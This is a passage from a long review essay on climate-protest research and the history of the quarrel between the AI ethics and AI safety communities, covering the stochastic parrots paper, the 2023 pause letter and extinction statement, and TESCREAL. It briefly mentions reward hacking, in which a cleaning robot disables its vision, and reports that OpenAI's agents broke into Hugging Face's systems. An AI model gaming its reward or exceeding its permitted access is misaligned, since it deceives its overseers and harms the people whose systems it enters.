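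Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers in 2015 and found that fear had a modest positive effect on average and worked better when the message told people what to do. They found no circumstances in which it backfired. But most of this research was about health, where one person can remove most of their own risk, which nobody can do with climate change.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran the largest test of the question, analysing answers collected from 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Each person received one of 11 treatments, or read a passage of literature as a control. One treatment was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Others made climate change feel closer in time and place, stressed the scientific consensus, or had people write a letter for a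 child to read in the future. The researchers measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies, both on 100-point scales, and asked whether people would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, people could complete up to eight pages of tedious number-sorting, and the researchers paid for a tree for every page completed.

The doom message was the best of the 11 treatments at getting people to share, raising the proportion willing to do so by 12.1%, and it worked even on people who doubted climate change. It did little for belief or average policy support. The most effective treatments for these were making climate change feel closer, which raised belief by 2.3 points, and the letter to a child, which raised policy support by 2.6 points. The doom message reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low to moderate (below about 65 out of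 100). It also reduced the number of trees people planted.

People may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience, since the treatments that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five treatments increased planting, but the doom message was not one of them. They also suggest, much as Witte does, that people who have just read about an enormous problem may feel that planting a tree is pointless. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Sharing was also a weak measure of action, because participants only said whether they would share one fact about meat and dairy. Still, the doom message made people more willing to share and reduced planting, so a campaigner who measured only sharing would have called it a success.

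Expert judgement is a poor substitute for testing. In a linked study, academics predicted the American results for belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote doing so.

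### Do radicals help moderates?

Haines found that donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as radicals became prominent, but this could not show which caused which, because groups sometimes turn radical when a moderate rival is already gaining support. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by inventing the groups and randomly assigning people to read about them.

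In the first experiment, which concerned animal rights, 1,116 American participants each read about two organisations. The second was always the same moderate group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on factory farms. Depending on the version participants read, the first demanded either better conditions for farm animals or an end to all human use of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails. Varying demands and tactics separately was clever, because real radical groups usually have both radical demands and radical tactics.

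Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two invented climate groups, support rose similarly, from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, and willingness to sign a petition or attend an event rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Both gains in support were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The best-fitting explanation was contrast. After reading about people who threw stones at oil workers' cars, participants thought the moderates less extreme and identified with them more.

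A radical demand did not have this effect. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Participants saw the second demand as much more radical, but it made no difference to how they rated the moderates on any measure. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand made people identify slightly more with the moderates but did not make them support the moderates more. It also cut support for the group making the demand from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger loss than radical tactics caused.

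Simpson and his colleagues admit that their design favoured contrast, since people read about the two groups one after the other. They add that opponents might persuade the public that moderates and radicals are the same people, which could turn the effect negative.

The best-known test outside the laboratory studied Just Stop Oil, a British group whose members blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Markus Ostarek, James Ozden and colleagues published the results in 2024, though Social Change Lab, the research organisation Ozden founded, had described them earlier. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people just before the blockade and again just after it. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group with similar aims, and to support it more. The estimated increases were 0.14 for identification and 0.09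 for support for each point of added awareness. Public support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

Not all of that rise can be credited to the blockade. A United Nations climate conference opened the day before the protests and filled the news. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points, so if the estimates are in the survey's own units, the extra awareness would account for roughly a third of the growth in average support. Participants were also not assigned to hear about the blockade, and those who followed it closely may have differed in other ways. Increased awareness was not associated with more support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but that could easily be chance.

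Later studies suggest the effect is real but fragile. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments, to study how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. Over 30 days, more coverage of the radicals coincided with warmer treatment of the moderates in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but with colder treatment in comments on right-leaning sites. Over longer periods the gains disappeared. Simpson and his colleagues had found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, but their participants had never heard of the groups, whereas German newspaper readers had been hearing about theirs for years.

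In Britain, opponents did try to tie moderates to radicals. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, concluded that the group had neither turned the public against climate policy nor won it over. In their small survey in July 2023, 83% of people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 out of 250 could say roughly what it wanted, an end to new oil and gas licences. They think the group's effect on the wider movement is still unclear. They are more concerned about its effect on the law, because the government cited the group to justify harsher penalties for protest.

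### Which findings apply to AI

The history of environmental justice is relevant to the dispute between critics of AI who focus on present harms and those who focus on catastrophic risk. In the environmental disputes, both sides could be right about the facts and still resent each other over money, staff and who made the decisions. This suggests that AI ethics researchers could make a stronger complaint than that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. They can ask what AI safety groups do to people they don't consult, and whether groups with close ties to AI companies can speak for people those companies harm. The history also suggests that reconciliation is likely to be limited to some hiring, a small share of the budget and cooperation against particular sites, most obviously data centres.

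The doom experiment is discouraging for pause campaigners who hope to win over doubters with warnings of extinction. Participants' average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, and the doom message backfired among the unconvinced minority. AI campaigners probably face a larger share of unconvinced people. But many climate doubters have a political identity to defend, and someone who has never thought much about AI may not, so campaigners need tests that use AI messages. The campaign strategist Chris Rose (2025), in *AI's War On Truth*, thinks expert appeals for a pause failed in 2023 and will fail again unless civil society groups build wider public concern.

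The flank experiments bear on the choice between a ban on superintelligence and milder rules such as compulsory outside testing. Pause advocates mostly march, petition and sign letters, so they pair moderate tactics with a radical demand. Just Stop Oil did the reverse: it blocked motorways for a policy that Labour, the main opposition party, supported. On Simpson's evidence it is the tactics that help moderates, so a demand for a ban may do little to make testing look reasonable, and it may cost the people who make it a good deal of support. (Politicians bargaining over a bill may react differently from survey participants, and nobody in these studies measured that.)

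None of this work tests the capability-skeptic frame. In every flank study, the radicals and the moderates agreed that animals suffer or that the planet is warming. The environmental equivalent of an AI skeptic would be a group that campaigned against oil companies while saying global warming was exaggerated, and no one has tested how such a group would affect others in the movement.

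## How AI ethics and AI safety grew apart, 2014 to 2022

Events in 2014 did much to shape both AI ethics and AI safety. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity unless researchers first learned to control it. President Barack Obama called for a 90-day review of "big data", the records and software companies were starting to use to decide who got a loan or a job. The review prompted computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists to start meeting as Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML), which grew into the main conference of AI ethics.

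In 2022 a well-informed outsider could still miss the split. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that November that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who quotes the remark in an essay on the two fields, finds it overstated but truer than one might wish.

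### Money, meeting places and first campaigns

AI safety started with arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky about hypothetical machines, and engineers had little to work on until 2016. That year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned the worry into five research problems. One was "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, like a cleaning robot that disables its vision so that it sees no mess. Rich technologists and effective altruists paid for much of the work. OpenAI began in December 2015 with backing from Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. The field had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so researchers published on laboratory websites and forums such as LessWrong.

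AI ethics drew on law, sociology and the civil rights tradition. From 2018 it had two annual academic conferences, now called FAccT and AIES. Universities and foundations supported it, but so did the companies it studied. Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible development, and Google employed Gebru.

The best-known early campaign in AI ethics was about facial recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst was wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women and almost never for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft soon announced improvements, which pleased some critics and alarmed others. The technologist Nabil Hassein had already asked whose interests a system would serve if it could reliably identify Black people. In May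 2019 San Francisco sided with the alarmed critics and banned its own agencies from using the technology.

Campaigners against predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen, first objected that the forecasts reproduced the bias in old police records, and some later objected that the forecasts were no good (Sharma, 2024, *To Be, Or Not To Be?*). Oakland and Santa Cruz banned the software.

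Safety researchers had no such product to ban. Apart from the Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons, they mostly asked for research funding and recruits. The two communities therefore had little practical work in common even before they quarrelled.

### Nobody offered "not building"

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, applied frame analysis to seven public statements of principle issued between December 2015 and May 2018. The issuers included OpenAI, the Partnership on AI, FATML, a coalition of human rights groups (the Toronto Declaration) and the ethics board of Axon, which sells body cameras to the police. Greene labelled passages and developed a set of themes, which Hoffmann and Stark reviewed.

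All seven statements assumed that AI was coming whatever anyone did. They assigned oversight to experts, mainly technical ones, and traced ethical problems to the design of a system and hardly at all to the business decisions behind it. None offered "not building" as an alternative, which left "better building" as the only way forward. The Toronto Declaration came closest, saying that companies should "consider not deploying" a system if they could not reduce a high risk of discrimination. Axon's board had no power to veto a product.

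Seven documents are a small sample, and companies were involved in several of them, so the study is better evidence of what institutions would sign than of what researchers believed. Google's AI principles, published just after the cut-off, did list things Google would not build, including weapons, though Google dropped that list in 2025. OpenAI's charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with any other careful project that came close to building human-level AI first, but it also promised to help that project, so human-level AI would still be built.

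Greene and colleagues put OpenAI and FATML in the same movement. They thought the important division was between the experts who wrote statements for groups like these and the activists who wanted certain systems abolished, such as technology workers who refused to build software for war or immigrant detention. They worried that companies would take up academic criticism and change it into something the critics might not recognise.

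### Stochastic parrots

In 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper critical of language models with Emily Bender and others. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she was fired. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of people signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its data rules. The paper came out the next month, with Mitchell listed under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

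In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations. Anthropic, founded the same year, raised $124 million in its first round. A research institute and a company have different funding needs, but the gap helps explain why ethics researchers later resented the money in AI safety.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The largest had grown from 8.3 billion adjustable numbers in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in 2021. They cited an estimate that training a single model while automatically searching for its best design released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. They argued that people in the Maldives would lose land to the warming while nobody built comparable models in their language. They also argued that the text companies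 collected from the internet was too vast for anyone to document, and that it overrepresented young people and rich countries, along with their prejudices.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that people who read fluent text assume somebody meant it and fill in the meaning themselves. It described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they go together. The paper called such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. Trust in fluent text can do harm. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them".

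Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to collect only as much data as they could document, and to imagine how a project might fail before starting it. They also wanted the field to back away from ever larger models. The Future of Life Institute made a similar request in its 2023 open letter, for very different reasons.

### Four claims in "just autocomplete"

People who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" may be describing how companies train it, denying that it understands, belittling what it can do, or commenting on how dangerous it is.

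The description of training was accurate in 2021, when developers showed the model text and adjusted it to predict the missing or next word. They have since added stages that train the model on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, so "autocomplete" now describes only the first stage.

Bender and colleagues argued categorically that the model has no access to meaning, because language pairs form with meaning and the training data contain only form. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders. It learns how they converse well enough to impersonate one of them, but when the other asks for help making a weapon against a bear, it has nothing useful to say because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

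Their claim about the models' ability was more careful. They granted that the models had "bulldozed" tests meant to measure understanding, but said the models did it by manipulating form. In support of this, scores could collapse when researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. They thought the models were dangerous, mainly because people would believe what they wrote. Some of their warnings even depend on the models being good at something, such as writing convincing propaganda in bulk for an extremist group.

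Knowing how a system was trained does not settle what it can do, because the training objective doesn't limit what the system may have to work out to meet it. A program that must predict the next line of a worked sum will do better if it can add. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in the board game Othello, giving it lists of moves and nothing about the board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. So a next-token predictor can build a model of a very simple world, though the experiment doesn't show that language models have a good model of the real one.

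The facts about how a system was trained don't settle how dangerous it is. That depends on what it can do, what people connect it to and who relies on it. Claiming that a system understands nothing doesn't help much either, since a chess program that understands nothing can still beat its programmer, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems whether or not they understood anything.

Bender and colleagues reply, with good reason, that claims about ability "must be carefully characterized" and that a model's training is evidence about its abilities, though not proof. A system rewarded for plausible text will produce plausible falsehoods. It will also do best on tests that resemble what it has read, so a company that says its model can practise law should have to show this on cases the model could not have seen. Another of their arguments gets stronger as models improve. Often nobody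 is accountable for the truth of what a model writes, as somebody is when a person writes, and fewer readers will notice this as the text gets better.

This argument puts the burden of proof on the companies, where it belongs. But if a company meets that burden, the argument gives no reason to expect models to stay weak. It supports rigorous tests and clear liability, which people who fear extinction could also support.

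### When is a warning criti-hype?

Lee Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post, *You're Doing It Wrong*, which was mainly about critics of social media. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises one of his examples, in which disinformation researchers accepted the platforms' claim that their algorithms could steer what people bought and how they voted, despite little evidence that they could. Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a scandal over election targeting, was "barely better than chance" at matching people with the right personality scores. Vinsel also borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would arise only if a technology worked as promised. Others soon applied the idea to talk of AI doom, as in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

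The charge also fits parts of AI ethics. Raji and colleagues point to audits of hiring software, which usually check whether the program selects women or minority applicants at a rate at least 80% of that for other groups. Auditors seldom check whether the program can tell a good employee from a bad one, and if it can't, making it fair doesn't solve the problem.

Emotion recognition is the clearest case. Companies sell software that they say can read a person's feelings from the face. The EU's first draft of its AI Act would have let them continue as long as they told people and protected the data. European campaigners argued that the software rests on a discredited theory that the same expression goes with the same feeling in everybody. Asking only for better privacy would have meant accepting that the software worked. The final law banned it in workplaces and schools but, as Sharma reports,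 left an exemption for criminal investigations. Disputing the companies' claims won the campaigners more than the disclosure rule in the draft, though political bargaining also shaped the result.

A warning is criti-hype if it depends on an ability that nobody other than the seller has shown. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) offers a usable standard for judging such abilities, under which a claim needs support from reproducible research or rigorous theory, must hold outside the original experiment and must be precisely worded. Some criticisms hold even if the ability is unproven. An employer who films workers' faces all day, for example, is intruding on them even if the software extracts nothing useful from the footage. Whether a company profits from the warning matters very little, because true warnings can sell products too.

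Warnings about future systems are harder to judge. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", and said that worrying AI will work too well assumes that it works at all. Their examples of failure included Michigan's fraud software, which had falsely accused more than 20,000 people claiming unemployment benefit, and a facial recognition trial by New York's transport authority, which had a reported error rate of 100%. But they had picked their 283 cases, dating from 2012 to 2021, out of a list of more than 800 because the technology in them had failed. The collection shows that companies sold many broken products, but it can't show how often AI works or what future systems will do.

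A forecast is criti-hype if it only repeats a company's sales plan. If it rests on a trend or mechanism that outsiders can check, it isn't criti-hype, even if it turns out to be wrong. The Hugging Face breach isn't criti-hype by this standard, because the victim had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved. A claim that the agents wanted their freedom would need separate evidence.

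### Measuring the divide

Two studies have tried to measure how far apart the fields are. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Roytburg and Miller (2026) gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They picked out the papers containing safety or ethics keywords and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between the fields, with only 9.5% using keywords from both. They then drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

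In that network, 83.1% of the links join people in the same field, compared with roughly half expected by chance for two groups of about these sizes. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

The gap between AI ethics and AI safety is real, but the 83.1% figure makes it look sharper than it is. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation used two groups, so it must have assigned these authors to one side or left them out.

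Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. But when they shuffled the labels, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of this concentration occurs in any field where a few people write with many others. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates the routes through the top 1%, but this also happens in the shuffled network.

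Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at topics instead of people. They compared 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, taken from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They describe four ways in which researchers handle the divide:

- radical confrontation, where each side tries to discredit the other
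- disengagement, where people avoid the argument and get on with technical work
- compartmentalised coexistence, where both sides attend the same events and talk past each other
- critical bridging, where they map their disagreements and work together on what remains

They favour the last, but admit that confrontation may be better when a compromise would give a company cover.

One of the researchers read all the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies. Only ethics papers dealt much with workplace surveillance by algorithm, unequal environmental damage or people's right to contest an automated decision. Almost all the papers on outsiders tampering with a machine's reward signals, or on machines that improve themselves or collude, were safety papers. Both fields worked on explaining how models reach their answers, unreliable benchmarks, weak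 governance, secrecy about training data and deliberate misuse, but often for different purposes. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure.

The wording of safety papers moved closer to that of ethics papers while hostility between the fields grew. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that part of the recent convergence may come from researchers on both sides using the same chatbots to write. The two sets of papers were also collected differently, one from conferences and the other from a hand-picked list of organisations.

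Neither study provides much evidence about activists. Most of the people who got facial recognition out of San Francisco's police department were not publishing at machine learning conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, where safety researchers conduct many of their arguments, and did not examine funding, which they suspect may drive the worst confrontation. Shared donors, joint events and signatures would be a better guide to whether campaigners cooperate, since people who share an interest in interpretability can refuse to appear at the same event, and people who would never write a paper together can testify for the same bill. Open letters with signatures to count were available from March 2023.

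## The open letters and the public quarrel, 2023 and 2024

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The first work in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), that fearmongering and hype overshadowed the letter's good ideas.

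### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute thought the problem was that companies were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody, including their builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and perhaps one day replace humanity. Ethics researchers had been writing about the danger of machine-generated propaganda for years.

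If the companies would not agree to a pause, the institute wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that everyone followed them. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and the computers used to train them, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm.

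Gebru and her co-authors thought the problem was what companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the world with synthetic text and images that repeated old prejudices, and gathering power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "digital minds" made this worse, because people who believe a machine has a mind trust it too much and blame it instead of its builders when something goes wrong. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as gig workers and migrants who face automated border controls.

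The two sets of remedies overlap a good deal. Both sides wanted watermarks and some form of liability, and both said unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. Gebru and colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either. Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since the institute had raised propaganda and asked for liability. But it had not mentioned the workers who filter disturbing text for chatbots, or the artists whose work companies had copied.

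In Benford's terms this was mainly a dispute over diagnosis, and it directly affected one remedy, the pause. The institute wanted to pause only systems more powerful than GPT-4, a limit that makes sense only if power is the danger. The pause would not have affected any product already on sale, whereas a disclosure law would have covered them all. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, also told Reuters that nobody could say what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

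Mitchell also complained that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk had signed it, and the Musk Foundation had become the institute's largest listed donor by giving it about $4.2 million in 2021. Musk had also set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also repeated a report that some signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. All this gave skeptics a reason to ask who would gain if OpenAI paused for six months, though it had no bearing on whether the race was dangerous.

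### One sentence from the people building it

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, took more care over signatures, confirming each one by email or personal contact. On 30 May 2023 it published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of those three had signed the pause letter.

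The difference in wording largely explains this. The pause letter blamed the laboratories for the race and told them to stop. The May sentence blamed nobody and proposed only making the risk a priority, so executives could sign it without committing to change their work. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned present dangers such as misinformation, and the Center called it "crucial" to address harms people were already suffering. But newspapers quoted the May sentence, which didn't mention present harms.

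Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, described how talk of extinction can benefit a company. It makes the product sound powerful, which helps attract investors and recruits. It can lead lawmakers to treat executives as the only people who understand the danger. It may also lead to rules so expensive that only large companies can comply, or to rules about some future system that leave today's products alone. Bristow and colleagues concluded that well-meaning academics could unintentionally promote corporate interests.

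Altman's conduct that month made the suspicion reasonable. Two weeks before the statement, he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. A week later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act, though he soon took this back. Company interest explains Hinton's signature much less well, because he had left Google that month so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

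The dispute was over how to present the risk of extinction, though it appeared to be over how serious the risk was. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could still consider it a mistake to say so in a one-sentence statement signed by Altman. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers had asked safety researchers only to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could admit this without lowering their estimate of the risk.

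### Was it a schism?

By the summer of 2023 journalists were describing a split between AI ethics and AI safety. In July Emily Bender published an essay whose title called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The word implies that the two fields were once united, but they had different founders, donors and conferences from the start. If they were never one movement, ethics researchers have no rift to repair, and they aren't dividing a common cause when they criticise the other group. Bender also thought rich people worried about extinction and not about biased software because they were unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

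The history mostly supports Bender, although Greene, Hoffmann and Stark placed OpenAI and the fairness researchers in one movement in 2019. Bender's remark about rich people is weaker. It may explain why some donors find extinction interesting, but the danger is no smaller if their reasons for worrying about it are selfish.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and traced the origins of the other side's ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas. Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to make people better than human. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect a machine that improves itself until it far outstrips us, and cosmists look forward to colonising and re-engineering space. Rationalists are the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries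 to reason better. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism, the view that what happens to people in the far future matters enormously to what we should do now.

Torres, a former longtermist, explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym TESCREAL began as a convenience. While drafting a paper, Torres and Gebru kept having to list the same affiliations. Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who had joined the extropians, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists.

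Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, to early twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism, which proposed to go beyond the human species altogether. In Gebru and Torres's account, the modern movement kept that aim but replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering and AI. They argue that the pursuit of AGI inherited the eugenicists' prejudices, and that companies use the language of safety "to evade accountability", as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* puts it. They also argue that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up share a vision of the future in which people become digital and spread through space, and disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

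Gebru also felt that these people were preventing her from doing her job. Ten years earlier they had been on the fringe of the field and she could avoid them, but now they provided much of the money.

The paper makes a second argument, which does not depend on genealogy. According to the abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system with a specific use by ordinary methods, but nobody can adequately test a system meant to do anything at all. David Parnas made a similar point about missile defence. The paper's argument supports building narrower systems, and people who fear losing control of AI could accept every step of it.

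Ozy Brennan replied to the genealogy with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan concedes that the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that human minds are nothing special. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and don't want to become digital.

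Brennan also denies that longtermism drives the worry. People who expect dangerous AI within a few decades, Brennan argues, fear for themselves and their children and need no theory about trillions of future people. The dispute is about whether the danger is likely, and on that question "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

Häggström, a mathematician whose work is mostly on the safety side, is angrier. He accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation from Hinton, who had called AI's replacement of humanity a more serious threat than bias. They left out the next 14 words, in which Hinton said bias and discrimination needed urgent attention too. Häggström nevertheless finds some support for Torres's suspicion that safety advocates will rejoin the race once they think they have solved the technical problem. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction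 statement and kept racing, and until about 2022 safety researchers had been reluctant even to discuss slowing down.

So the genealogy has some use in deciding whom to trust, but it doesn't show whether AI could escape control. It also fits some of the most prominent people worried about AI badly, since Hinton and Bengio made their careers in neural networks and took up AI risk late. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, still uses the genealogy to argue that the threat of apocalypse spurs developers to build AGI first, and that the humanity they promise to save does not include Black people.

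The TESCREAL dispute is about diagnosis, specifically about who is to blame. Torres and Yudkowsky are not allies, even though Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky wants.

### A false binary, or a shared battle

Bristow and colleagues wanted to calm the quarrel. They argued that "ethics" and "safety" were stereotypes with misleading names, since longtermism is a theory in ethics and a wrongful arrest caused by biased software is a safety problem. Opinions on how capable AI is, whether companies have too much power and whether developers should publish their models do not divide neatly into two camps. The two groups also supported many of the same policies. The atmosphere was so bad that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and decided not to name the people who had commented on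 drafts.

They acknowledged that something was at stake. They thought one of the root differences was how likely each side considered AI that nobody can control, and that this fed the arguments about urgency, money, regulation and good faith. They recommended testing contested claims, including the distraction claim, and advised each side to say publicly when it agrees with the other. That advice addresses the dispute over presentation, but a critic who thinks the chance of uncontrollable AI is negligible will go on disagreeing with one who thinks it substantial, however politely they talk. The claim of a false binary therefore describes the people well, since they hold all sorts of combinations of views, but it is a poor description of the question they disagree about.

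A bolder proposal had appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 March 2023, just before the pause letter. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, Gideon Futerman, who worked on the governance of solar geoengineering and posted as Deogin (2023), argued that it hardly matters politically whether AI is a stochastic parrot or close to superintelligence, because either way the harm comes from a few unaccountable companies. If the systems are stupid, companies use the promise of AGI to hide the damage they do, and a stupid system could still cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. If the systems are nearly superintelligent, the research itself is reckless. Futerman concluded that in both cases people should slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and restrict the companies' power. Futerman also pointed out that quite small coalitions had held up geoengineering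 for a decade.

David Mathers objected in the comments that the expected harm in the two cases is vastly different. A one in ten chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths, which hardly any ordinary benefit could outweigh. Someone who puts the chance at nearly zero has to weigh false arrests, lost jobs and pollution against whatever good AI does, and may well find that the good is greater. Mathers pointed out that wind farms kill some wildlife and we build them anyway. The nuclear example is also an argument for keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, which is a much smaller demand than stopping AI.

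Futerman answered that the essay was for people who already thought the risks too high, whatever their reason. For them, the size of the harm makes little difference to what they should do next. This is a fair reply, but it leaves out everyone who has yet to decide. A better answer might have been that weak AI would also bring smaller benefits. If AI is as feeble as skeptics say, it will not cure diseases or make anyone much richer, so small harms may be enough to count against it. Mathers's point about remedies still holds. A skeptic who wants to stop bad uses has no obvious reason to support a ban on research, apart from Futerman's worry that research builds up the companies and makes careless use more likely.

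This was a friendly dispute over the remedy. Soon there was a law to support, and people could see how such a coalition would behave.

### California's SB 1047

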